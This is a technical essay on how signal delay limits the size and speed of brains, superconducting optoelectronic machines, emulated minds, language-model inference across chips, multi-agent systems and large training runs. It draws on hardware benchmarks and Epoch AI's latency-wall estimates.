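The formula is more useful for comparing hardware than for explaining the brain. Shainline's proposed machine uses superconducting circuits as neurons and sends signals between them as faint pulses of light. Its synapses, the connections between neurons, are about 19 micrometres wide, compared with 0.024 for biological ones, partly because optical components can't be much smaller than the wavelength of the light. But light is 150 million times faster than a signal at 2 m/s, which more than makes up for the larger synapses. Shainline estimates that, at any given frequency, the pool could hold about ten billion times as many synapses as a biological one. The estimate leaves out the space needed for cooling and long-range fibres. He adds that if the true factor were only the square root of this, it would still be 100,000.

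Light also avoids a delay that grows with the number of connections rather than with distance. Each neuron in a random network of a million needs more than a thousand connections for a signal to reach any other neuron within two steps on average. An ordinary electronic circuit can drive only about ten others directly, because every extra wire adds resistance and capacitance, which slow the signal. Engineers therefore make artificial neurons share lines, and messages queue when the lines are busy. A pulse of light can be split among as many destinations as it has photons without slowing down.

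Shainline works out how fast a rhythm several systems could sustain. The crossing times below are for light in a vacuum.

| System | Size | Crossing time | Shared rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centre | 100,000 m², about 320 m square | about 1 microsecond | 1 MHz |
| Asteroid | 60 km across | 0.2 ms | 1 kHz |
| Earth | 20,000 km along the surface to the far side | 67 ms | a few hertz |
| Asteroid belt | billions of metres between asteroids | several seconds or more | none |

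The data centre would work much like a brain on a faster schedule. Shainline's neurons could fire 20 million times a second, or 20 times in each cycle of the shared rhythm. A biological neuron at its peak rate of 200 Hz fires about 33 times in a theta cycle. The two systems are therefore similar in proportion, though the data centre runs through its cycles some 170,000 times faster. (It would have to be somewhat smaller, or slower, if its signals went through optical fibre.)

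The Earth-sized network is a different kind of system. Shainline imagines thousands of regions the size of a data centre, each integrating its own information every microsecond, with the whole network doing so several times a second. If the network ran at 4 Hz, each region would complete 250,000 of its own cycles for every worldwide one. A human brain at 6 Hz needs almost twelve hours to complete that many, so the regions would in effect work alone between worldwide cycles.

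Shainline doubts that the asteroid belt could be one mind. He expects it to form a community of minds that communicate by light as people do by speech. He does not say this of the Earth-sized network, although it is more divided than the belt when measured by the number of local cycles that pass while a signal crosses it. An asteroid that integrates at 1 kHz completes only about 3,300 cycles while a signal travels a billion metres. The Earth-sized network looks more like a mind only because its slowest rhythm matches a human one, and the formula does not require a mind to have a human rhythm.

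The need for electricity might limit the size of such a network before signal delay did. Shainline estimates that the circuits would use about 10 watts per square metre, and that cooling them to about 4 degrees above absolute zero would take a kilowatt for every watt they use. A data centre with 100,000 square metres of circuits would then need a megawatt to run the circuits and a gigawatt to cool them. A few thousand such data centres would need roughly all the electricity the world now generates.

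### The hardware in 2026

Nobody has built a machine of this kind that is large enough for delay to matter. By 2020 Shainline's group at NIST had connected a silicon light source to a superconducting detector on the same chip. According to *Optoelectronic Intelligence*, the link had an efficiency of 5 × 10⁻⁷, while a large system would need about 10⁻³, or 2,000 times as much. The group had also routed light between two layers of ten nodes each. It later built synapses that respond to single photons, and Lab Manager reported that the next milestone was combining them with on-chip light sources to make complete neurons. By 2025 the team had demonstrated the computations of synapses and of dendrites, the branches that collect a neuron's inputs (Shainline, Primavera and Chiles, *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neural Networks*, 2025).

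Shainline and three NIST colleagues have since founded a company, Great Sky, which announced in March 2026 that it had joined the components into complete neural networks. *Superconductors and Light Will Transform AI* (Shainline, 2026) describes three designs that the company had sent for manufacture within a year. By the company's own account, the first sorted small images at up to 10 million frames per second, the second recognized speech at over a million words a minute, and the third can be reprogrammed for different networks and has 1,008 adjustable parameters. By comparison, Shainline puts the number of synapses in the human cortex at 1.6 × 10¹⁴.

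In October 2026, Brookhaven National Laboratory and its partners reported that they had run Great Sky's largest chip so far on recorded data from a fusion experiment in San Diego. According to ExecutiveGov's *Brookhaven-Led Team Tests Superconducting AI Chip*, the chip kept up with a million samples per second. The team was still preparing its paper and planned to show a network ten times larger by early 2027.

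The tests give some support to the claims about speed, but they can't check the claims about size. Shainline says the neurons can signal at up to 100 MHz. At that rate, light travels 3 m in one cycle, which is ten times the width of the largest module on the company's near-term plan, a 30 cm wafer.

### Trading size for speed

A mind's largest possible span depends on how fast it thinks. Sandberg gave a human-like software mind a tenth of a second to integrate its information, which limits its span to 30,000 km. If the mind runs k times faster, it has only 0.1/k seconds, and the limit shrinks to 30,000/k km.

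| Speed relative to a human | Integration time | Span with one crossing per thought | Span with ten crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 30,000 km | 3,000 km |
| 1,000 | 0.1 ms | 30 km | 3 km |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 microseconds | 30 m | 3 m |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.1 nanoseconds | 3 cm | 3 mm |

In optical fibre, each span is a third shorter.

Even so, a mind could be large and still run at high speed. A sphere 30 m across has about ten million times the volume of a human brain. Shainline expects a wafer to hold about 40 billion parameters. If one parameter is equivalent to one synapse, a network with as many synapses as the human cortex would need 4,000 wafers, which would fit easily into a hall 30 m long. If each thought takes one crossing, a machine the length of a human brain, about 15 cm, could run at about 200 million times human speed before delay began to constrain it.

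An exact copy of a human brain in software would have to be more compact, because it would have to reproduce the timing of individual signals as well as the pace of whole thoughts. The thickest fibres between the hemispheres carry a signal across in about 3 ms. Light travels 900 km in that time, so the two ends of such a fibre could be at most 900 km apart at human speed, and 90 cm apart at a million times human speed. A designer could place the parts that exchange the fastest signals next to each other, and the other parts could then be further apart.

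### Hanson's fast minds

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) works out what this trade would mean for a society of such copies, which he calls ems, short for emulations. He assumes that engineers learn to copy human brains into software well before they can write human-level AI from scratch, and then applies standard economics and physics to the result. The typical worker in his scenario is a kilo-em, which thinks a thousand times faster than a human.

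Sandberg applied the limit to the width of a single mind, and Hanson applies it to the distance between minds. Ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality if the signal delay is shorter than their reaction time, so kilo-ems must be within 15 km of each other. This figure fits a human reaction time of a tenth of a second. A kilo-em would react in a tenth of a millisecond, in which light travels 30 km, or 15 km each way. By the same rule, ems a million times faster than humans would have to be within 15 m of each other. Keith Henson's limit of 300 m allows a longer wait for a reply.

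Distance therefore affects where ems put their hardware in Hanson's cities. Ems slower than kilo-ems can deal with anyone in the city without moving their hardware. Faster ems, and those whose work depends on many others, pay for space near the centre, though the very fastest are often at the edges. Speeds cluster at a few standard levels, each about eight times as fast as the one below, because ems often need to run at similar speeds to talk to one another. Cities may divide into districts by speed.

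On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that a growing firm or city would tend to slow down, at least at its top speeds, because more of its members would notice the delays. Slowing down would let each member talk naturally with a wider range of others. He adds that if two tasks need close coordination, a firm can give both to one very fast em, so that no messages have to travel between two minds. A single em might write all the parts of a large program, or fill the top thousand management jobs in a company. It would know each task less well than a specialist and would lose time switching between them.

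Cost limits this solution. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to rise in proportion to its speed up to about a million times human speed, and more steeply beyond that, with a maximum speed of perhaps a billion times human speed. Most ems could not afford to run so fast that signal delay would confine a mind to a single building.

Henson predicted that ems would run as fast as physics allows, because quick thinking attracts mates, and that their civilization would split into separate cultures about 300 m in radius. Hanson replied in *Henson On Ems*, on Overcoming Bias, that ems don't reproduce sexually and that running a million times faster should cost a million times more. He also disputed the link between delay and the size of a culture, since people maintained integrated cultures when messages took weeks to arrive and still have many separate cultures now that messages arrive almost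 instantly. The size of cities has depended more on how far people can commute in an hour than on message delay. Hanson accepts that ems might form some unit of organization within the distance that allows easy conversation, but he expects important dealings between ems well beyond it.

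## A language model writing one answer

The largest language models no longer fit on one accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as a GPU. Several accelerators share the work on every word and have to wait for one another many times per word. Companies usually run these models slowly enough that the chips could be kilometres apart if the speed of light were the only limit. In practice the chips are in the same cabinet or hall, and nearly all of the delay between them comes from the equipment and software at each end.

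### How engineers divide a model

A language model writes text in tokens, each a short word or part of a word. It turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by large tables of stored numbers, called the model's weights or parameters. The output of the last layer determines the next token. The model adds that token to the text and starts again at the first layer.

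*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built and runs a model whose weights anyone can download. The model has 671 billion parameters in 61 layers. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 671 GB. An Nvidia H200, a widely used accelerator, has 141 GB of memory, so the weights alone would nearly fill five of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents a next-generation model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

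Engineers can split a model between its layers, so that one chip holds the first few layers, another holds the next few, and each passes its results to the next. This takes few exchanges between chips, but it doesn't make an answer arrive sooner, because only one chip works on that answer at a time. The others can meanwhile work on other people's answers, so total output rises, as Davies, Crago and colleagues explain in *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025).

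Engineers can also split each layer across all the chips, so that they work on the same token at once. This speeds up a single answer because each chip has to read only its own slice of the weights from memory, and for a single answer the reading takes longer than the arithmetic. But each chip computes only part of a layer's result, and the chips have to add their parts together before any of them can continue. They do this twice in each layer, once after attention, which draws in information from earlier tokens, and once after the feed-forward network, which processes each token on its own.

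DeepSeek-V3 divides its feed-forward networks differently. A typical layer has 256 small networks, called experts, and sends each token to eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. The experts sit on different chips, so the layer needs one exchange to send out the token's numbers and another to collect the results. Zhao and colleagues count two exchanges in each of the 61 layers, or 122 per token.

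The chips must run these exchanges one after another, because each layer needs the output of the layer below it and the first layer can't start on a new token until the last layer has produced the previous one. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes 61,000 serial exchanges. Since every layer contributes to every token, the time per token is the model's integration time.

### What an exchange consists of

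*SiFAR* (Taneja, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) measured how long eight H200 chips in a single server take to exchange and add up their partial results. With 8 KB of data, a typical amount when a model writes one answer at a time, this took 5.11 microseconds. Moving and adding the numbers took 1.96 microseconds. The other 3.15 microseconds were spent at barriers, where every chip waits for confirmation that the others are ready or have finished.

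Distance accounts for almost none of the 5.11 microseconds. The exchange involves about five crossings: a message that the data are ready, a request, a reply, a broadcast of the result, and a message that it has arrived. If the chips are a metre apart, the crossings take about 25 nanoseconds, or half a per cent of the total. Bandwidth hardly matters at this size either, since the first stage of the exchange takes about as long with 64 KB as with 8 KB.

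The chips also spend little time waiting for the slowest among them. They run identical operations on equal amounts of data, so after the first exchange of each token they reach the barriers almost together. What they wait for is the news that everyone has arrived. (Chips that hold different experts can wait longer, because some experts get more tokens than others. Taneja's team avoided this by giving every chip a slice of every expert.)

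Switches add to the delay between servers. Zhao's team timed 64-byte messages over InfiniBand, a fast type of network common in supercomputers. A message took 2.8 microseconds between servers on the same switch and 3.7 between servers on different switches. The longer route normally passes through two more switches, so each extra switch and its cable added about 0.45 microseconds. The times were 3.6 and 5.6 microseconds over a form of Ethernet, which is cheaper, or about 1 microsecond per extra switch.

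If the first InfiniBand switch adds as much delay as each of the others, about 2.3 of the 2.8 microseconds come from the processors, network cards and software at the two ends. A message over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between chips, took 3.33 microseconds within a single server, longer than the InfiniBand message took to reach another server.

| Part of the delay | Time in microseconds |
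|---|---|
| Travel through 1 m of cable | 0.005 |
| Travel through 100 m of fibre | 0.5 |
| Each extra switch | 0.45 (InfiniBand) or 1 (Ethernet) |
| Waiting for the slowest of eight chips | near zero after the first exchange |
| Moving and adding 8 KB among eight chips | 1.96 |
| Confirming that all eight are ready and have finished | 3.15 |

Confirmation is the largest item, and much of it was avoidable. Taneja and colleagues gave each chip a second storage area, so it could write new data without first checking that the others had finished reading. They had the switch add up the numbers on the way. They also let the chips fetch data without waiting for confirmation, then check afterwards that the data had been ready and repeat the exchange if not. Together these changes cut the exchange from 5.11 to 2.44 microseconds without moving the chips closer together. As a result, a small model,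 Llama 3.1 8B, wrote 18.6 per cent faster.

DeepSeek has also changed its software so that its accelerators send commands directly to the network cards, rather than through an ordinary processor, as is usual. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that engineers merged many small programs, so most layers of a newer model need only 11 separate ones to process a token while writing.

The delay ratio, S, leaves out nearly all of the delay in this exchange. At the 2 GHz that Bostrom gave for a processor, a signal crosses a metre of cable in about ten clock cycles, so S is 10, but the exchange takes about 10,000 cycles. The signal's travel time would equal the other delays only if the chips were about 200 m apart, assuming five crossings, or 1 km apart, assuming one.

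### How far apart the chips could be

Suppose a model has 60 layers with two exchanges in each, and everything except the travel of the signals is instantaneous. If the model has to write r tokens per second and each token needs n exchanges, then signals of speed v can cover at most

d = v / (n × r)

in each exchange. In optical fibre v is about 200,000 km per second. With n = 120 and r = 100, each exchange has 83 microseconds, and the chips can be about 17 km apart, the width of a large city. At 10,000 tokens per second each exchange has 0.83 microseconds, and the limit is about 170 m.

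If the engineers instead cut the model once, between two layers, and put the halves at separate sites, each token needs one trip to the second site and one trip back. The return trip is needed because the first layer has to receive the finished token before it can start on the next. With n = 2, the sites can be up to 1,000 km apart at 100 tokens per second.

| Tokens per second | Time per exchange, 120 exchanges | Distance, 120 exchanges | Distance, cut once between layers |
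|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 833 microseconds | 170 km | 10,000 km |
| 100 | 83 microseconds | 17 km | 1,000 km |
| 1,000 | 8.3 microseconds | 1.7 km | 100 km |
| 10,000 | 0.83 microseconds | 170 m | 10 km |

These distances are upper limits. They leave no time for arithmetic, for reading weights or for switches, and they assume straight fibre and one crossing per exchange. With the five crossings of the exchange that Taneja's team timed, 17 km shrinks to 3.3 km, and 170 m to 33 m. (Links between distant sites bring further problems, of bandwidth above all.)

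At the top of the range, the equipment sets a stricter limit than light does. Even at 2.44 microseconds each, 120 exchanges take 0.29 ms. A 60-layer model divided this way therefore couldn't exceed about 3,400 tokens per second, even if its chips were touching and did their arithmetic instantly. To reach 10,000, engineers would need faster exchanges or fewer of them per token.

A model can write an answer in fewer passes by guessing ahead. DeepSeek-V3 has a small extra module that predicts the token after the next one, and the full model checks the guess with little extra computation. Zhao and colleagues report that 80 to 90 per cent of the guesses are right, which makes the model write about 1.8 times as fast. At 100 tokens per second, that would raise the size limit from 17 km to about 30 km.

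### Bigger machines, bigger models

People read about four to seven tokens per second, so a chatbot gains little from writing much faster than that. But before answering, newer models often write long chains of reasoning that nobody reads, so every increase in speed shortens the wait for the answer.

Davies and colleagues, at Nvidia, estimated how fast hardware could go. They calculate the time per token as

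T = max(arithmetic, memory) + exposed delay

The first term is the time it takes to do the arithmetic or to read the weights and stored text, whichever is longer. Exposed delay is the time for exchanges between chips that can't overlap with other work. The projections below are for one user with a text of 128,000 tokens, on accelerators with the memory in use in 2025.

| Chips | DeepSeek-V3, tokens per second | Llama 3 405B, tokens per second |
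|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52 | 80 |
| 32 | 195 | 271 |
| 128 | 657 | 743 |

In this range the larger machine generates an answer faster, though the argument from signal delay might suggest the opposite. Splitting the weights among more chips saves more time on reading them than it adds in exchanges between chips. But sixteen times as many chips make DeepSeek-V3 only about 13 times as fast, and the larger Llama model about nine times as fast.

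The projections assume shorter delays than Taneja's team measured. Davies and colleagues assume three exchanges per layer, each taking 0.2 microseconds in groups of fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 in larger groups. Taneja's team measured 5.11 microseconds per exchange with only eight chips, and 2.44 after all their improvements. If each exchange among the 128 chips took 5.11 microseconds, DeepSeek-V3 would write about 460 tokens per second instead of 657.

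Taneja and colleagues measured the speed of smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B took 2.73 ms per token on one H200 chip and 1.43 ms, or about 700 tokens per second, on eight. The eight chips were less than twice as fast as one, partly because exchanges between them took up 30 per cent of the time. Without these exchanges they would still have been only about 2.7 times as fast as one, because there are also delays inside each chip and the chips don't use their full memory bandwidth.

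Enlarging the model, as opposed to the machine, raises the shortest possible time per token. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) finds that this minimum grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. In measurements from 2022, Google's PaLM models took 4 ms per token with 8 billion parameters, 13 ms with 62 billion and 32 ms with 540 billion. The largest had 68 times as many parameters as the smallest and took eight times as long per token.

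A simplified calculation shows how a square root can arise. Let N be the number of parameters and n the number of chips, and suppose that reading takes less time as n grows while exchanges take more:

T = aN/n + bn

The constants a and b depend on the hardware. T is smallest when n = √(aN/b), which makes the two terms equal and gives T = 2√(abN). A model four times as large would run best on twice as many chips and take twice as long per token. In a real machine the delay needn't grow in proportion to n, but adding chips still makes reading faster and exchanges slower.

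*Inference economics of language models* describes network delay as a bigger constraint on large-scale use than memory speed, while Davies and colleagues put memory first. The two views are compatible because the main constraint depends on the hardware. Reading the weights takes most of the time when there are few chips, but exchanges between chips take most of it when there are many chips or much faster memory. Davies and colleagues also find that with eight to thirty times the memory bandwidth, the delay of an exchange becomes a main determinant of speed.

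They conclude that hardware can generate over 2,000 tokens per second for one user, but that reaching 10,000 will require smaller models, shorter texts or new methods that let a model do more of its work in parallel.

### Why 72 chips

The fastest links still connect only a small group of chips. For years, that group was usually the eight chips in one server. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 chips in a single cabinet, and according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, AMD has committed to providing test results in 2026 for its own 72-chip system.

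Cables are one reason the group is this small. The NVL72 uses copper, which at these data rates carries a clean signal for only a metre or two. Optical links reach much further but need extra parts that cost money and use power. The speed of light isn't the limit here, because a cabinet is only about two metres tall.

Bandwidth is another reason. Each chip in the NVL72 can send 900 GB per second to the rest of its group, while a chip on the InfiniBand network that DeepSeek used can send 50. Zhao and colleagues work out what this means for DeepSeek-V3 when each chip processes 32 tokens at a time, each for a different answer. A token is a list of about 7,000 numbers and goes to nine experts. Each number takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back, so one layer's two exchanges take

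3 × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes / 50 GB per second ≈ 121 microseconds

The estimate doubles this time for each layer because the chips alternate between two batches of tokens, sending one while processing the other. Over 61 layers the total is 14.8 ms per token, which limits each answer to 67 tokens per second. If the chips exchanged data at 900 GB per second, the two exchanges would take 6.7 microseconds, and the limit would rise to about 1,200 tokens per second.

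That second limit leaves out latency, which is too large to ignore at such speeds. If each of the two exchanges also has a fixed delay of 3 microseconds, the time nearly doubles and the limit drops to about 640 tokens per second. On the slower network, the same 6 microseconds would have added only 5 per cent to the time.

Cost also favours small groups of chips. Zhao estimates that a network costs about $4,400 per connected device with two tiers of switches and $7,500 with three. The third tier also adds delay. Davies and colleagues consider dividing a layer among no more than 128 chips, saying that an exchange among more would take too long.

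Limited bandwidth between servers influenced how DeepSeek-V3 processes text. Its designers divided the experts in each layer into eight groups, one per server, and allowed each token to be sent to at most four servers. Information sent to another server could then cross the slow network once and spread over the fast links inside that server. A brain that must limit its long-distance wiring is modular in much the same way, though here the scarce resource was bandwidth and the designers could later change the design. *DeepSeek-V4* removes the limit on the number of servers to which a token may be sent.

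### Many copies in one building

A data centre may hold tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, but it doesn't usually run one model across all of them. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), a complete set-up for DeepSeek's model took up 12 servers with 96 accelerators. A building with 100,000 accelerators could hold more than a thousand such set-ups, and no copy would need to hear from another in order to write its next token. (Training is different, because there the copies have to combine what they learn.)

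DeepSeek's own service used an average of 227 servers over 24 hours in February 2025, and 278 at peak, according to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025). Each server had eight accelerators, so there were enough for about 19 set-ups of the size that LMSYS used, or 23 at peak. The servers produced 168 billion tokens over the day, or 1.9 million per second. Since a single answer advanced at only 20 to 22 tokens per second, the service must have been writing more than 90,000 answers at any one time.

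The pace per answer was slow largely because that lowered the cost. A chip can use each weight it reads from memory for many answers at once. In Taneja's tests, generating 256 answers at once instead of one made each answer over 3.5 times slower but produced roughly 70 times as many tokens in the same time. A company that wants cheap tokens will therefore run its models well below the speed that signal delay permits.

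Each copy also divides its work by stage. Some chips read the user's text and others write the answer. DeepSeek's servers averaged 73,700 tokens per second when reading and 14,800 when writing, which implies that about 95 of the 227 were reading and 131 were writing. (The overview gives these rates for each accelerator, but they are for a server of eight, as in Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). Only then do the numbers add up.)

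The two stages can run much farther apart than the layers of a model can. DeepSeek-V3 stores about 70 KB for each token it has read, so a text of 5,000 tokens yields 350 MB. The reading chips send this to the writing chips once per answer. At 50 GB per second, that takes 7 ms, and putting the two groups of chips 100 km apart would add half a millisecond. Newer systems split the work further. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, uses a third group of chips to process images.

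Larger linked groups make each copy more productive. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 7,583 tokens per second per accelerator on the 72-chip system, 2.7 times as many as with the older chips. The newer accelerators are also faster individually, so the wider links account for only part of the gain.

### Agents that exchange text

Separate copies can work together by sending one another messages. An agent is a language model that acts in steps, such as running a program or looking something up, and uses each result to choose the next step. In a demonstration Anthropic published in April 2026, nine agents worked in parallel on a problem in AI safety research and shared their findings on a common forum. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that they closed 97 per cent of the performance gap that the task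 measured, in 800 hours of combined work, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. This was the company's own test on a single problem, but it shows that copies can make progress together while connected only by text.

Anthropic now runs far more agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to company figures released in September and reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. They may not all have been working on the same thing, and the figure doesn't measure how much they communicated.

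Signal delay hardly matters to agents that write at DeepSeek's 21 tokens per second. A 200-token message takes almost ten seconds to write, but only a tenth of a second to reach the far side of the Earth through 20,000 km of fibre. Even at the speed of light, travel would take as long as writing only if the agents were almost three million kilometres apart, more than seven times the distance to the Moon.

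Other delays in an agent's work are long too. At Anthropic, a monitoring program checks every action, usually within seconds, before the agent carries it out. The company analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If the 30,000 agents made all of them, each agent made one about every 80 seconds on average, which is 800 times as long as a message takes to cross the world.

Agents can be so far apart because they exchange so little data. To produce one token, the experts of DeepSeek-V3 and the rest of the model exchange about 190 KB in each layer, or 11.5 MB over all 61 layers. Much of this is the same list of numbers sent to nine places, but agents exchange text, and a written token holds only about four bytes. A group of agents is therefore far more modular than any single agent. Each acts on its own text and the messages it has read, so even agents in the same building don't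 share one current body of information.

Faster agents would benefit more from being close together. At 10,000 tokens per second, a 200-token message takes 20 ms to write, and sending it to the far side of the Earth would take five times as long. For the trip to take no longer than the writing, the agents would have to be within 4,000 km of each other.

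## A training run in one data centre

Thousands of times a day during training, the copies of a language model have to combine what they have learned, and none can continue until they have. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of 2026, on about 100,000 accelerators at one site in Texas for 90 to 120 days, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026). Signal delay adds little time to a run of this size. It would become an absolute limit for runs about 20,000 times as large, and even then most of the delay would come from chips, switches and software, not from the speed of light.

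### Layers and steps

A model learns by predicting text that already exists. In each training step, it takes in a batch of text, often millions of tokens long, and predicts every next token. The chips then work backwards from the errors to calculate the gradient, which lists how each weight should change to improve the predictions. The step ends when the chips have adjusted the weights.

Within a training step, each layer needs the output of the layer below it on the forward pass and the gradient from the layer above it on the backward pass. The steps must also run in order, because each gradient depends on the weights that the previous step produced.

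The training text is already complete, so the chips can process all the tokens in a batch at once, whereas a model that is writing has to produce each token before it can start the next. Even a batch of four million tokens therefore takes only one pass forward through the layers and one back.

The integration time of a training run is the length of one step. When the step ends, the weights reflect the entire batch, and every copy of the model starts the next step from the same weights.

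### Sharing a step among thousands of chips

To train a model, engineers divide it between layers, within layers and by expert, much as they do when it generates text. They also run many copies side by side, each on its own part of the batch, and average the copies' gradients at the end of the step. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Falcon-180B, a model with 180 billion parameters. Its makers ran 64 copies, divided the layers of each copy into eight groups and spread every layer over eight chips, for a total of 4,096 chips (64 × 8 × 8).

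If the whole batch moved through the layers together, only one of the eight groups would work at a time. Engineers therefore cut the batch into pieces, so that the first group can start on the second piece while the next group works on the first. With p groups and m pieces, the share of time that a chip spends working is

m / (m + p − 1)

When a batch of training data passes through eight groups of chips in sequence as one piece, each group is busy 12.5 per cent of the time. Splitting the batch into 32 pieces raises this to 82 per cent, and newer schedules remove nearly all of the remaining idle time. A chip can wait a long time for a particular result without sitting idle, as long as it has another piece to work on.

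### When the pieces get too small

In 2024 Ege Erdil, a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, and David Schneider-Joseph modelled how far this division can go. They asked how large a training run can be if it has to finish within three months. Runs can last longer, but Epoch AI notes that they rarely exceed six months, because the hardware and methods would be out of date by the end of a longer run.

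The model assumes that developers train on 20 tokens per parameter. This is the Chinchilla rule, which Hoffmann and colleagues derived in 2022 by looking for the best model that a given amount of arithmetic can buy. Each token takes about six operations per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs

6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP

A model with ten times as many parameters therefore needs a hundred times as much arithmetic, and a hundred times as many chips to finish in the same three months. But if the batch size stays the same, each step needs only ten times as much arithmetic. Each chip then does a tenth as much arithmetic per step, and each step has to finish in a tenth of the time.

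Small shares are inefficient. Multiplying two square tables of numbers, each d numbers wide, takes about 2d³ operations but moves only about 3d² numbers in and out of memory, so halving d halves the arithmetic a chip does for each number it moves. At its fastest precision, Nvidia's H100 accelerator needs tables roughly 900 numbers wide to keep its arithmetic units busy. Links between servers are slower than memory, so a server of eight H100s needs a share about 26,000 numbers wide.

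Erdil and Schneider-Joseph searched for the best way to divide the work at each size of training run. With H100s, the chips' efficiency starts to fall markedly at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which corresponds to a model with around 15 trillion parameters. With the older, slower A100, this happens at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI explains that the H100's arithmetic improved more than its connections did. Faster parts lead to a smaller system here, as they do in Sandberg's formula for the radius of a synchronised machine.

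Developers can go past this point if they accept less work from each chip. In a typical case, eight times as many chips would do about four times as much work. At the latency wall, adding chips no longer increases the total work done.

### The latency wall

The shortest possible training run follows from the two chains:

least run time = number of steps × serial exchanges per step × latency per exchange

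Let B be the number of tokens in a batch, k the number of layers and t the latency of one exchange. The number of steps is 20N/B. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count two multiplications per layer on the way forward and two on the way back, with an exchange between chips after each, so a step contains 4k exchanges. That gives

least run time = (20N/B) × 4k × t

Here Epoch AI uses a batch of four million tokens, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds. The other rows follow from those numbers and a run length of 90 days.

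| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Serial exchanges per step | 480 |
| Shortest possible step | 4.3 ms |
| Steps that fit into 90 days | 1.8 billion |
| Tokens in those steps | 7.2 quadrillion |
| Parameters, at 20 tokens each | 360 trillion |
| Size of the run | 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP |

Epoch AI rounds these to 400 trillion parameters and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The largest possible number of parameters, N, is inversely proportional to the latency, and training compute grows with the square of N, so halving the latency quadruples the limit on training compute. Errors in the latency estimate are magnified in the same way, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider their figure uncertain by one or two powers of ten.

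A step has to leave time for all 480 exchanges, so the wall comes long before a step becomes shorter than the latency between two nodes. *Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* (2026) places the wall at that later point and still cites the thresholds of 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³¹.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* starts from very different assumptions but reaches a similar estimate. It counts four multiplications per layer in each direction because it includes attention as well as the feed-forward network. The number of layers below follows from its other figures.

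| Assumption | Three-month estimate | Nine-month estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | 4 million tokens | 60 million tokens |
| Layers | 120 | about 830 |
| Exchanges per layer and step | 4 | 8 |
| Latency per exchange | 9 microseconds | about 15 microseconds |
| Wall | 2 × 10³¹ FLOP | 6 × 10³¹ FLOP |

The longer run and larger batch would greatly raise the limit on their own, but the deeper model and slower exchanges cancel most of the gain. Longer delays between servers would lower the nine-month figure to 7 × 10³⁰. The two estimates therefore agree partly by luck.

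A training run should probably last no more than about nine months. Epoch AI estimates that beyond that length, a developer would get a better model by starting later with better chips and methods. It also finds that the training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest runs would reach nine months around 2027. Tripling the time in the three-month estimate would raise its wall ninefold, to about 2 × 10³².

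Both estimates cover training on existing text. Many newer models also go through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from how well they turn out. It must write each answer one token at a time. At 1,000 tokens per second, an answer of 10,000 tokens takes ten seconds, more than 2,000 times as long as the 4.3 ms step. If every step had to wait for new answers of that length, only about 780,000 steps would fit into 90 days.

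### What the nine microseconds contain

About half of the 9 microseconds is time spent on the chip itself. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph timed multiplications on an A100 and found that even the smallest took about 4.5 microseconds, because the chip has to start a program, fetch the numbers and finish up. The other half is an allowance for communication over the network.

That allowance is optimistic. In Epoch AI's nine-month estimate, an exchange among eight chips in one server takes 9.2 microseconds on top of the 4.5. An exchange across 16 servers takes about 50 microseconds in total. About 40 of those are spent passing results up and down a tree of servers, and that time grows with the number of levels. Travel through fibre would take the full 9 microseconds only if the chips were 1.8 km apart.

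Suppose the signal's travel time were the only delay. If the chips that share a layer were ten metres apart and each exchange took one crossing, the 480 exchanges would take 24 microseconds instead of 4.3 milliseconds. The formula would then put the wall at 5 × 10³⁵ FLOP, more than 30,000 times higher.

The formula leaves out the end of each step, when all copies of the model average their gradients and signals have to cross the whole site. Completing 2 × 10³¹ operations in 90 days would take about 2.6 billion H100s running at full speed. With 72 chips to a cabinet and 2.5 square metres of floor per cabinet, they would fill a square 9.5 km wide. A signal in fibre would take 95 microseconds to cross it and return, which is about 2 per cent of a 4.3 ms step but four times as long as the 24 microseconds of exchanges between layers.

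A larger run also needs more chips to finish in the same 90 days, so the site gets wider and each step takes longer. On these assumptions the limit comes out at about 8 × 10³² FLOP, on a site nearly 60 km wide. Removing all the switching and software would therefore move the wall only about 40-fold, and from there on the machine's own size would hold it back. (This is a rough figure. Faster chips, or a building with many floors, would shrink the site and raise the limit.)

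### Larger batches

A developer who can't shorten the training steps can try to take fewer of them. Epoch AI considers larger batches the most plausible way past this limit.

A gradient from a small batch is noisy, because it depends on which texts happen to be in the batch. A larger batch averages out some of the noise, and at first, doubling the batch halves the number of steps. Past a certain size, known as the critical batch size, the gradient is already accurate and more text adds little. McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the progress made in one step is roughly

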